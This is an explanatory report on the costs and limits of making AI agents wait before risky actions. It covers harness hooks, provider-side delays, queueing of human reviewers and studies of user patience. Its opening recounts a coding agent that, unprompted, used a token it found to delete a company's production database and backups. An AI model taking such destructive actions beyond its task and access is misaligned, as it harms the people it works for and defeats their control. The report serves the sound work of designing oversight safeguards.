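# What it costs to slow AI agents down, and whether delaying only risky actions is enough

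## What an enforced delay is and what it can cost

An AI agent is a system in which a language model takes actions through software tools, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. Agents often act faster than people can follow, and some of their actions are hard to undo. An enforced delay is one safeguard against their mistakes. Software outside the agent makes it wait before an action it has chosen takes effect, so that a person or an automatic monitor can cancel the action. An agent that keeps stopping takes longer and gets less done. An obvious way to limit this slowdown is to delay only actions that could do serious harm.

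In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, in about nine seconds. Leib (2026) relays the account of the founder, Jeremy Crane, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing changes. It hit a credential mismatch and, unprompted, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume's backups were deleted too. PocketOS lost three months of reservations and faced about 30 hours of disruption.

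Railway already delayed this action, but only for deletions made from its web dashboard. According to the provider's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a customer who deleted a volume there had 48 hours to undo it. The same command sent through the API, the interface for other software, deleted the volume immediately. The agent used the API, with an access token it had found on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account.

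Railway keeps separate off-site backups and restored the database within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, so the incident caused an outage but no permanent data loss. Another customer may have lost data permanently. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume that vanished on 13 April, a Railway employee said that API deletions were permanent and had no grace period. That customer may not have been using an agent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour wait to API deletions, and its changelog entry *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) gives the agent incident as the reason.

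Abdelwahab describes the company's design rule as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". One incident is not enough to tell how often such a rule would help. This incident was also a favourable case for a delay, because people quickly notice a missing production database. A 48-hour window helps much less with an error that nobody is looking for.

### Where the delay sits in the agent's work

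Agents work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness, an ordinary program that surrounds the model, sends the model the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which is one action through one tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which ends the turn. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

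The model doesn't act on the outside world directly. It produces a request, which the harness then carries out, and an enforced delay is a wait between those two steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already lets users intervene at that point with a hook, a small program they supply. Its *Hooks reference* documents a kind of hook that runs before a tool call and can stop it. The example hook checks shell commands that begin with `rm`, which deletes files, and refuses any that contain `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking. A hook that instead waited sixty seconds for someone to cancel and then let the command through would impose an enforced delay.

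The service that receives the command can also impose the delay, as Railway does. A hook on the user's machine covers only the agents that run under it and only the commands it can recognise. A check for `rm -rf`, for example, would have missed the web request that PocketOS's agent used to delete the database. A delay at the provider covers every caller. It can also let the agent keep working, because the provider can reply immediately that it has scheduled the deletion. A delay in the harness ordinarily stops the agent's loop, because the model needs the result of one step before it can take the next.

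### Four things that are easy to mistake for a delay

An enforced delay gives a person or monitor time to cancel an action, so it has to stay long enough for that however fast the machine is. Agents are also slow for reasons unrelated to safety. In the tests in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), each step took the main agent 3.75 seconds, and a second model that checked every action added 1.57 seconds. *SARC* (2026) also counts such checks as adding to the length of a step. These seconds are a by-product of computation that faster hardware would shrink, and they give nobody a chance to cancel an action.

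An approval prompt, which asks a person to say yes before an action runs, is more like an enforced delay, but differs in what happens if the person doesn't respond. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, execution pauses until the user responds. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, describes a home-made version. His assistant can use reading tools freely, but code outside the model assumes that any tool without a read-only label changes something, and queues its calls until he confirms them in an app, within a window of at most ten minutes. If he ignores the request, the calls don't run and the work isn't done, whereas under an enforced delay the action would go ahead unchecked. Up to six identical calls can share one confirmation, which saves some tapping, but Lambert acknowledges that his assistant cannot change any records in the background.

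A rate limit caps the number of actions an agent may take in an hour. It slows a runaway agent and limits the damage from many small errors, but each action under the cap still takes effect immediately. PocketOS lost its database to a single API call, and any workable cap would allow at least one call.

An outright block prevents an action from running, as Anthropic's `rm -rf` hook does. Claude Code then shows the model the reason and continues. A block doesn't need anyone's attention, but it also prevents legitimate uses of the action, and someone will eventually need to delete a volume.

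### What the waiting costs

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that the costs of oversight can undermine the main reason for deploying an agent, which is its ability to work on its own. They justify accepting those costs on the grounds that agents operate at superhuman speed and that there may be no safe state to go back to after an irreversible action.

The most direct effect of a delay is higher latency, the time from a request to its result. Throughput, the amount of work finished per unit of time, can also fall, but not always. If a company runs fifty agents in parallel, each task may take longer while nearly as many tasks finish per day, provided that other work fills the idle time. Delays can also frustrate users, which affects safety because a user who loses patience may switch the safeguard off.

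Even without an enforced delay, users can be unsure whether an agent is saving them time. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports on trials of CowPilot, a web agent that shares tasks with its user. The agent's part of a standard task took 93.1 seconds on average, and participants gave a neutral average rating of 4.05 when asked whether they had finished faster than they would have alone. They had to keep watching the agent, and inspecting each step slowed the work further.

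A held action, one that is waiting out its delay, is safer only if someone examines it in time, and that review is itself a cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that keeping a human in the loop often disappoints because decisions can come too quickly and people tend to trust automated systems more than they should. A delay gives reviewers more time, but it doesn't correct their tendency to trust the system too much.

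*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggests that misplaced trust in agents is hard to correct. Participants oversaw an agent whose work sometimes contained a silent defect, an error with no visible sign, and they often expressed high confidence after missing one. Those who detected a defect tended to spend longer on the task, but this doesn't show that delays help, because careful people may simply take longer, and forcing a careless person to wait need not make them careful. Visible failures seemed to make participants more attentive, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects on the task straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they give reason to doubt any safeguard that relies on someone staying alert through a long run of harmless actions.

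### Deliberate pacing

*Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, November 2026) offers a way to weigh these costs against each other. It distinguishes speed, the output of software per unit of time, from pace, the way that speed is spread over time. It defines deliberate pacing as adjusting when and how an agent proceeds so that people have a real opportunity to oversee it. In the paper's example, an agent picks a dependency, outside software that the rest of the program will rely on, and immediately builds components and tests around it. A developer who reviews the result at the end may have to undo a lot of work to reverse that choice, but one who steps in too early may not yet know enough to judge it.

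The proposal draws on a review of 20 sources about why people deliberately slow software development down. Eight are academic and 12 are grey literature, such as blog posts. Reichel and colleagues searched academic databases for software development paired with phrases like "slow food" and "slow travel", and searched Google for the "slow code movement". They sorted the sources into five themes: software quality, long-term sustainability, care and ethics, resistance to acceleration, and the search for an appropriate pace. Two of the sources, however, argue that a company in a fast-moving market sometimes has to build quickly and improve quality later.

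Except for the few that discuss AI coding, these sources assume that developers write the code themselves and think as they write. An agent separates the thinking from the writing. It can add a dependency quickly, but a person still needs time to work out whether the dependency is worth having. This is the best argument in the paper, but it is also a reason to be cautious about the review, which mostly covers people pacing their own work.

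Reichel and colleagues would judge a slowdown by how much it delays execution, how much human attention it requires and what opportunities for oversight it creates. The last criterion matters most, because it counts against any pause, however long, in which the reviewer lacks the information to decide or can no longer change the outcome. A manager could not use these criteria to work out how many hours of delay one prevented mistake is worth, and the paper contains no experiment that could supply that figure. Its plans for future work include comparing continuous monitoring, pauses before consequential decisions, and review after the fact.

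### Delaying only the risky actions

A blanket delay adds the same wait to every tool call, while a selective delay applies only to actions that someone has judged irreversible, costly or visible to outsiders. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls in a task, at the 3.75 seconds per step that *SAFETY SENTRY* measured. Without a delay, the task takes twelve and a half minutes. A one-minute blanket delay stretches it to more than three and a half hours. If the one-minute delay applies to only four of the calls, the task takes sixteen and a half minutes. Both call counts are invented, but a gap this large explains the appeal of selective delays.

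*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes a related case for computer security, where some defences have to act too quickly to consult a person. It proposes that an accountable person define in advance which actions the machine may take at full speed, with an audit afterwards. The organisation must be able to reverse these actions soon enough to tolerate a mistake. Other actions wait for approval or stay off limits. The paper argues that requiring approval for every urgent action would give only the appearance of oversight, and that organisations would end up removing the requirement.

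The arithmetic shows at most that delaying only risky actions avoids most of the waiting, and only if the software can pick out the right four calls. A risky call that the software mistakes for a harmless one runs at once, with no protection. Whether delaying only risky actions keeps most of the protection also depends on whether anyone checks the held calls during the wait, and on how much harm can build up from the 196 calls that aren't held.

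No published experiment appears to have delayed working agents and measured both the harm prevented and the usefulness lost. One of the closest studies, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), used simulated agents and tested waiting as a way to avoid duplicate actions. When an agent cannot tell whether a request went through, sending it again may repeat the action, such as making a second payment, so the agents waited before checking. Where completion times varied widely, a five-minute wait led to the right result in 67% of cases and a one-hour wait in 84%, at an average of 49.9 minutes per episode. Attaching a unique key to each request, so that the service could recognise a repeat, worked better. Of 432 late requests that agents sent again with the original key, none took effect twice. The study measures the time spent waiting and shows that a quicker remedy sometimes exists, but it does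 not include a human overseer.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) studied 48 people overseeing an agent, but it varied when they confirmed the agent's steps and imposed no waits. The remaining evidence is less direct and comes from studies of slow computer responses, replays of recorded agent runs, and waiting periods in other industries. None of it involves a person deciding, during a delay, whether to stop a live agent.

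## How delays lengthen tasks and reduce the work done

The time a delay costs is easier to estimate than the harm it prevents, because most of it is simple addition. For steps that must happen one after another:

task time = the sum, over those steps, of (model time + tool time + enforced delay)

*Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) splits the first two terms. Model time is the wait for the first token (a word or piece of a word) plus the time to generate the rest. Tool time is the time per call multiplied by the number of calls. As faster chips and shorter answers reduce model time, the same enforced delay takes up a larger share of the task's total time.

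A delay normally lengthens the task by its full amount, because the model needs each result before it can go on. A delay adds less time, or none, if it falls outside the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another. Suppose an agent needs results from two helpers working at the same time. One spends ten minutes testing a program, and the other spends four minutes preparing and sending an email. A five-minute delay on the email doesn't lengthen the task, because that helper still finishes a minute before the tests do. An eight-minute delay adds two minutes. *DynAMO* (2026), a scheduler for teams of industrial agents, similarly saves time by overlapping the agents' reasoning, without making any single agent faster.

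Today's coding agents leave little room for delays to overlap. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex for their everyday work. The average step contained only 1.2 tool calls, so most delays would directly lengthen the task. When a step does contain two calls, the software can hold both at once, so the task is delayed only once. An agent that can do other work while an action waits would also lose less time.

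### How long a step takes without a delay

How much a 30-second delay harms a task depends on how fast the task was without it. The figure of 3.75 seconds per step in *SAFETY SENTRY* is an average over 277 steps in 50 test cases, so the tasks were short, at five or six steps on average. Zhu and colleagues found much slower steps in everyday coding, averaging 11.5 seconds for the model and 16.8 seconds for the tools.

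The medians were 4.9 seconds and 0.1 seconds. The gap between mean and median comes from a few very long tool calls. Calls of more than a minute made up 4% of all tool calls but 85% of the tool time. The mean is the right figure for estimating the total time of a long task, but this one may be too high for a baseline without delays. For Claude Code, tool time was measured from the call to its result, so it could include time spent waiting for a person to answer a question or approve a command.

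*SARC* assumes that a strong model takes tens of seconds per step, without measuring it. The split of running time between model and tools also varies. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with two open-weight models on five benchmarks, and the models took 71–98% of the running time. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tools and other software took at least as much time as the model in five of ten applications. They took 90% of the time in an agent that runs machine-learning experiments, some of which last for hours. A 30-second delay would hardly matter next to an experiment that long, but it would be eight times the length of a step in the *SAFETY SENTRY* test.

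### A task with 200 tool calls

The earlier example of 200 tool calls at 3.75 seconds each (12.5 minutes without delays) is long but realistic. The median session in the *TraceLab* data had 25 calls, but one in ten had more than 176. *RECEIPT* (2026) records heavier use by six professional developers, whose 107 Claude Code sessions contained 91,469 calls, or about 850 per session, including calls by sub-agents.

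The table shows how a 30-second delay affects this task and a slower one that takes 28.3 seconds per step, the *TraceLab* average. The 0.8% is an estimate of the share of agent actions that are irreversible, and the 22% comes from research on sorting actions by risk.

| Share of calls held | Calls held | Time added | Total at 3.75 s per step | Total at 28.3 s per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 12.5 min | 94 min |
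| 0.8% | 1.6 on average | 48 s | 13.3 min | 95 min |
| 22% | 44 | 22 min | 34.5 min | 116 min |
| All (blanket delay) | 200 | 100 min | 112.5 min | 194 min |

The time added equals the number of calls times the share held times the length of each delay. A blanket delay makes the fast task nine times as long and roughly doubles the slow one. Holding 0.8% of calls adds little time to either task. Holding 22% avoids most of the time a blanket delay would add, but it still nearly triples the length of the fast task. To keep the fast task within 10% of its original length, the software could hold at most 1.25% of the calls, or two or three out of 200.

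The 48 seconds is an average over many tasks. If every call had the same independent 0.8% chance of being risky, about a fifth of tasks would have no held calls, and about one in thirteen would have four or more. The number probably varies more in real tasks, since an agent that only reads files would have no calls held, while one that deploys software may have many. The delays may also bunch together within a task. Yuan and colleagues found that agents tend to inspect things first, then edit files and run commands. If risky calls follow the same pattern, most of the waiting would come near the end, when the user is expecting a result.

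The table also leaves out the time it takes to decide which calls to hold. At 1.57 seconds per call, the guard model in *SAFETY SENTRY* would add more than five minutes over 200 calls, over six times the 48 seconds of delay. LlamaGuard, an older guard model that returns only "safe" or "unsafe", took 0.15 seconds per call in the same test, or 30 seconds over 200 calls.

To limit this overhead, *SARC* proposes that a check should take no longer than the tool call itself and shouldn't need another call to a language model. Checking a structured field, such as a payment amount, takes between microseconds and a few milliseconds. *SARC* gives two reasons for avoiding a second model call. The first is that it would double the time per step, which is too pessimistic for a small specialised model, since *SAFETY SENTRY*'s guard added about 42%. The second is that a model used as a check is as unpredictable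 as the agent it checks, a problem that a faster guard doesn't fix.

Long delays can also cost money. Providers keep recently processed text in a cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at every step. Zhu and colleagues found that cached text began to go missing after gaps of about five minutes and was almost always gone after an hour. The median Claude Code step in their data reused about 126,000 tokens. At the prices they list for recent Claude Opus models, reading that much text from the cache costs about 6 cents, and processing it again costs about 79 cents. A six-minute delay can therefore cost about 70 cents more than a four-minute one, which is a large increase given that the average step costs 11 cents. The harness could avoid this by refreshing the cache during the wait, as Zhu and colleagues suggest doing while users are thinking.

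### When longer tasks mean less output

How many tasks a company must run in parallel to keep up its output follows from Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961:

tasks in progress = tasks finished per hour × hours per task

The law holds for long-run averages in any system where work doesn't pile up indefinitely. If the company finishes ten tasks an hour and each takes 12 minutes, it has two tasks in progress on average. If delays lengthen each task to 22 minutes, it needs about 3.7 tasks in progress to keep finishing ten an hour. If it can run the extra tasks, its output stays the same and each customer waits ten minutes longer. If it can't run more than two at once, its output drops to about 5.5 tasks an hour.

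One reason for such a limit is that a person may be able to follow only one task at a time. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) recorded people as they built software by describing what they wanted to an AI tool. While the tool was generating, they spent 61% of the time watching it and 13% on other useful work. The useful share rose from 9% in the first half of a person's waits to 17% in the second, so people seem to learn to use the time. These waits had no fixed length to plan around, though, and someone who knows that a delay will last ten minutes may be more willing to start something else.

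The user often holds up a session more than the agent does. In the *TraceLab* data, users' pauses took up 64% of session time, even when Zhu and colleagues counted any pause of more than an hour as one hour. The average session had 101 tool calls, so a 30-second delay on every call would more than double the time the agent spends working. It would lengthen the whole session by a little under half, provided the user's pauses stayed the same.

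A delayed action can also tie up something that other agents need. Suppose several agents take turns using a test database for five minutes each, so that twelve can use it in an hour. If each agent keeps the database locked for another five minutes during a delay, only six can use it in an hour, and starting more agents only makes the line longer. It would be better to impose the delay before the agent locks the database, where the task allows it.

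Delays can also tie up memory that agents share. Chang and colleagues examined 35,037 sessions of a commercial coding agent and found that the median session was executing for only 20% of its lifetime. Each session's sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs commands, stayed reserved while the session was idle. Enforced delays would add to that idle time, so a server with room for a fixed number of sandboxes would finish fewer tasks. Engineering can partly relieve this limit. In one of their experiments, moving idle sessions out of active memory reduced memory use by a factor of 4.6.

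Running more tasks to make up for delays can reduce total output. When Yuan and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous agents on a two-GPU server from 15 to 25, the speed of each request fell from 30 tokens a second to 10. If all the agents were generating at once, total output fell by more than 40%. The agents' contexts no longer all fitted in memory, so the server kept discarding text that it soon had to process again. Unlike these active agents, a held task generates nothing while it waits, but the server must still keep its context in memory or process it again afterwards.

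A provider's rate limits can have a similar effect. A cap on simultaneous sessions directly limits the number of tasks in progress. A cap on tokens per minute is less of a problem, because each delayed task uses its tokens more slowly, but it can still be a constraint if it applies to newly processed text and the delays outlast the cache.

### Queues for a reviewer

If a person has to look at each held action, that person may well be the tightest limit of all. *SARC* models human review as a queue, in which actions arrive at random and the time per review varies. With one reviewer, the average wait before a review begins is:

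waiting time = load ÷ (reviews possible per hour − actions arriving per hour)

Load is the number of actions arriving for review divided by the number the reviewer can handle in the same time. A reviewer who needs 2 minutes per action can handle 30 an hour. If 15 arrive each hour, the load is 50% and the average wait is 2 minutes. The wait rises to 8 minutes with 24 arrivals, 18 minutes with 27 and almost an hour with 29. With 30 or more, the queue grows without limit.

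If agents ran ten of the 200-call tasks per hour and the software held 0.8% of calls, one reviewer could handle the 16 held actions. If it held 22%, there would be 440, which would take at least 15 reviewers. *SARC* concludes that when an organisation chooses its rule for sending actions to people, it must also decide how many reviewers to employ.

The harm an overloaded reviewer causes depends on what happens when time runs out. In the paper's worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager's approval, and the software refuses it if nobody answers. A long queue of these requests therefore makes the company lose legitimate orders. If orders instead went through automatically after an enforced delay, a long queue would let some through unreviewed, and the company would have waited without getting the protection of a review.

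This also means that the 30-second delay in the table could work for an automatic monitor but is too short for a human reviewer who needs two minutes. On *SARC*'s assumptions, with 16 actions arriving per hour, the delay would have to last about 13 minutes for the reviewer to finish 95% of reviews in time. At 1.6 held calls per task, that adds about 20 minutes to each task, compared with 48 seconds in the table. Letting the reviewer release harmless actions early would reduce the added time to six or seven minutes per task. So even a delay applied to very few actions can slow an agent considerably if it has to give a busy person time to check them.

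Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general model of people checking AI output, in which the wait also depends on how much the review times vary:

waiting time = load ÷ (1 − load) × (1 + v²) ÷ 2 × average review time

Here v is the standard deviation of the review times divided by their average. For the reviewer who receives 24 actions an hour, the average wait is 4 minutes if every review takes exactly two minutes. It is 8 minutes when v is 1, as *SARC* assumes, and 20 minutes when v is 2. Review times for agents' actions seem likely to vary a lot, since a reviewer can probably see at a glance that most actions are harmless, while a few need investigation.

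In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, each extra minute a reviewer spends on one action catches fewer errors than the minute before and keeps everything else in the queue waiting. As the queue grows, a reviewer who wants to minimise the total time lost should therefore examine fewer actions and spend less time on each. This describes efficient behaviour in theory, and they didn't observe any reviewers, but it suggests that a backlog would weaken the checking even if everyone acted sensibly.

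*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. Once the queue exceeds that limit, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. Slowing or pausing agents protects the quality of review but reduces output.

### Work that loses value while it waits

Counting finished tasks treats a late result as equal to a prompt one, which is wrong for work with a deadline. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) studied deadlines using simulated laboratory decisions. A model had to accept or reject a sample, and the software automatically rejected the sample if the answer came too late. Accepting a good sample earned one point, accepting a bad one lost a point, and rejecting earned nothing. Removing the sample also carried a tiny penalty. The study compared quick answers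 from Claude Haiku 5.5 with answers it gave after reasoning.

With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, 45% of the reasoned answers to 1,200 decisions arrived in time. On average, these were worth only about 0.05 points more than automatic rejection, while the late ones would have been worth about 0.25 points more. The slowest answers tended to matter most, but they arrived too late to be used. Multiplying the share of on-time answers by the average value of an answer predicted a benefit of 0.047 points per decision, about twice the actual benefit of 0.023.

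One of their tests comes fairly close to an enforced delay. The clock started when the measurement became available, so the measured time included a median of 4.6 seconds in which the software prepared its requests and spaced them out. With 2.1 seconds allowed, this pause alone made at least 96.5% of answers late, and reasoning had no advantage over answering quickly. With 60 seconds allowed, reasoning was ahead by 0.143 points. The same pause of a few seconds removed nearly all the value under the short deadline but did little harm under the long one.

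These decisions were artificial and had exact deadlines, and nobody used the pause to check anything, so the numbers don't apply to selective delays. Barazandeh and colleagues found the overestimate again when they repeated the test on 300 new decisions, but it depended on what happened to late answers. When they rescored the answers as though the software accepted the sample by default, the usual calculation instead underestimated the advantage of reasoning at some deadlines.

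The same kind of error could affect estimates of the losses from selective delays, because risky actions may also be urgent. A payment, for example, may have to go out before a cut-off time. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, ten of which are worthless if late, and the software delays the ten that are risky. If risk and urgency are unrelated, the delays make one action worthless on average. If the ten risky actions are also the ten urgent ones, the delays make all ten worthless, although the average delay per action is the same. To measure these losses, a company would have to record how much value each delayed action lost.

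## How long people will wait for a chatbot's answer

Delays can also reduce the work an agent does, because users who are tired of waiting may ask for less or move to a faster product. Researchers have studied people's patience with slow computers since the 1960s, and some have recently studied it with chatbots.

Usability guidance has long relied on three thresholds for response time. A response within about 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, one within about a second doesn't interrupt the user's train of thought, and after about ten seconds the user's attention starts to drift. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) traces these thresholds to early research, including a 1968 analysis by Miller. Miller also suggested that a pause of around four seconds can disrupt a dialogue with a computer.

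These are rough guides, and tolerance varies with the task. Scrolling or dragging something across a screen needs a response within 0.2 seconds, while people tolerate pauses in conversation. In an older experiment that Tan and colleagues describe, adding even half a second to every action in a data-visualisation tool led people to explore less of the data and learn less from it.

The thresholds apply to the time until a computer first responds, which may be well before it finishes. Most chatbots stream their answers, displaying words as the model produces them, so users can start reading before the answer is complete. A chatbot can therefore take half a minute to finish an answer without showing users a blank screen for ten seconds.

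### Higher ratings after a longer wait

Tan and colleagues tested delays on both sides of the ten-second threshold. They recruited 240 adults in the United States who already used AI assistants and gave each three tasks to complete with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some participants created things, such as a slogan. Others worked on advice, such as a reply to a friend who was considering a new career. The first word of every answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the participant's group, and the rest followed at a fixed speed. The server requested each answer immediately and held it back until the delay was over.

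Longer waits didn't detectably reduce how much participants used the assistant. They sent an average of 6.2 prompts for creative tasks and 5.1 for advice. The delay did affect how they rated the answers. On a seven-point scale, they rated thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness rose from 6.19 after 2 seconds to 6.44 after 9, but ratings after 20 seconds didn't differ reliably from either. The delay had no detectable effect on trust or frustration.

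The comments suggest why people might think better of an answer they had to wait for. Of the 140 people who said they had noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. About 45% said it made little or no difference. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, especially after the longest waits, and only 7% described the delay as frustrating or disruptive.

The unchanged behaviour is weak evidence of how long people would wait by choice. The participants were earning $4 for finishing the tasks and had no faster assistant to turn to. Each also experienced only one length of delay, so they had no other to compare it with. However, twelve participants, seven of them in the 20-second group, reported changing how they worked, for example by putting more into each prompt to avoid another wait.

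### Pauses in spoken conversation

People seem much less patient when talking to a machine. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people wore virtual-reality headsets and spoke with nine computer-generated characters, including a shop clerk, a hotel receptionist and a museum volunteer. A language model wrote the characters' replies. The system needed about 1.5 seconds to respond, and the researchers delayed some replies until 4 or 6.5 seconds had passed.

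When the characters gave no sign of activity during the pause, participants rated those that paused for 6.5 seconds worse on every question than those that paused for 1.5 seconds. They felt less engaged and more uncomfortable with the slower characters, thought them less competent and were less willing to talk to them again. At the end, 33 of the 54 participants chose a slower character as their least favourite, compared with about 18 expected by chance.

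Maslych and colleagues conclude that delays above four seconds damage the experience, which is close to Miller's figure. They tested only three delays, so their data give a less exact limit than that. Without any filler, participants found characters with a four-second delay slower than those with a 1.5-second delay, but didn't rate them significantly worse on the other questions.

The researchers also tried two ways of filling the pause. A loading icon with a processing sound made no significant difference to any rating. Participants felt that a character responded faster when it touched its chin and said something like "Hmm, let's see...", but they didn't find it significantly more competent or engaging than a silent one. Most still said they would prefer these gestures in future products.

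The results probably differ from Tan and colleagues' partly because of speech, since a silence of several seconds between two people usually means something is wrong. The study design may also matter, because each participant met both fast and slow characters in the same session, which makes slowness easier to notice and resent. Users of agents experience a similar contrast if most actions run immediately and a few are delayed.

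### Votes and follow-up questions

Paid participants can't show whether a slow chatbot loses users. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines this question using records of people who were free to leave. Its first source is compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models, see the answers side by side and can vote for the better one. The analysis of waiting times covers 324,029 conversations. The median answer took 20 seconds to complete, and the median visitor waited 26 seconds for the slower of the two answers.

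Simply comparing fast and slow answers would be misleading, because hard questions tend to get long answers and the best models often take the longest. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated how much longer each answer took than usual for the same model and amount of text. As a further check, they used how slow a model was for everyone else on a given day, since delays caused by congestion probably had nothing to do with what a particular visitor had asked.

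Slower answers had no detectable effect on how many votes they won. The congestion estimate for doubling the response time ranges from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4, which is consistent with some harm but rules out a large benefit.

Longer waits did make visitors less likely to ask a second question. They asked one in about 23% of conversations, and each doubling of the wait reduced that by about 1.3 percentage points. The congestion estimate was similar but much less precise. Most of the drop came in the slowest conversations. The rate barely changed across the fastest 80%, where median waits ran from 10 to 40 seconds. It was 0.9 points lower in the next tenth, where the median wait was 55 seconds, and 3.6 points lower in the slowest tenth, where the median was 111 seconds, a loss of roughly one in six follow-up questions.

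The second source was WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record their chats. Replies there were faster, with a median wait of 6 seconds. In 4.4 million replies from 2023 to 2025, doubling the wait reduced the chance that the user sent another message by roughly one percentage point, from a base of 39%. Most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next fastest tenth, which suggests that people used to quick answers notice small delays.

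The WildChat result was clear for GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the data, but weaker for newer models. For GPT-4-class models and o1, which together wrote about 72% of the replies, the ordinary comparison showed only a small loss, and the congestion estimate was indistinguishable from zero. The value of a missing message is also hard to judge, since some people stop because they have what they came for. On compar:IA, visitors who had waited longer were about as likely as others to return within a week.

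These findings are more consistent than they appear. Users rate an answer after the wait for it is over, but asking another question means waiting again, so they can think well of a slow answer and still decide not to ask for a second one. Votes between two answers are even less informative about waiting, because a delay that affects both can't change which one wins. The studies also covered different ranges of delay. Tan and colleagues' longest delay was 20 seconds before the first word, while most of the loss on compar:IA came when complete answers took nearly a minute or more.

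A company that relied on satisfaction scores could therefore conclude that its delays were harmless even though people were using the agent less. It would need to count how many tasks people start, how many they abandon and how often they switch off safeguards.

### The labour illusion

*The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) reports five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. People could prefer a site that made them wait over one that returned identical results instantly, provided that the slower site appeared to be working for them, for example by listing the airlines it was searching. Seeing this effort made people feel that they owed the service something in return, and they valued it more. Buell and Norton called this effect the labour illusion.

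The benefit came from the display, not the wait. Chen and colleagues recount that people valued the service more when it showed them the search, while changing the number of sites it actually searched made no difference. In experiments with waits of 10 to 60 seconds, people valued the service more with the display at every wait length, but their valuations tended to fall as the wait grew. The site needed only enough delay to show the search.

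Chen and colleagues found something similar on compar:IA, using a feature that saved money by reusing stored answers. When a model had already answered a question, the site chose at random between showing the stored answer and generating a new one. The software should have displayed stored answers gradually, but a fault shortened the pauses. Half of the stored answers appeared in full within 0.3 seconds, while new answers to the same questions took a median of 4.3 seconds.

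Visitors disliked the instant answers. Among 265 texts that received votes in both forms, the same words won 57% of votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once, ignoring ties. Voters more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect. This effect is far larger than any either study found from waiting alone, but its cause is uncertain. People may take gradual text as evidence of effort, or they may find it easier to follow. Chen and colleagues propose telling some readers that software sets the pace, which should weaken the effect if it depends on apparent effort.

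What a chatbot displays during a wait can also change people's impression of it. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), participants asked a chatbot for help with a bad habit or a difficult feeling. Some saw "thinking" text for five seconds before the reply. They found the chatbot warm and caring when the text was about emotional support, and competent and trustworthy when it was about expertise. The wait was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the words. Participants thought a chatbot that showed no thinking was making minimal effort.

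Tan and colleagues' experiment is a partial exception, because their participants saw only a pulsing cursor during the delay and still rated the answers as more thoughtful. Many of them assumed that the AI was deliberating. But the effect was small, and participants rated answers no more thoughtful after 20 seconds than after 9.

### OpenAI's return to faster answers

OpenAI could observe impatience on a much larger scale when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and added a router to ChatGPT. The router sent each question either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the share of free users using reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

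In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on its $5 plan, together hundreds of millions of people. They now got a fast model unless they chose a reasoning model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays a WIRED report that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer.

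That explanation comes from one unnamed source. OpenAI told WIRED that feedback from these users showed they preferred the standard chat. OpenAI also had a financial reason for the change, since reasoning models cost more to run. The router affected which model wrote the answer as well as how long it took, so a fall in use wouldn't show that the wait caused it. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers.

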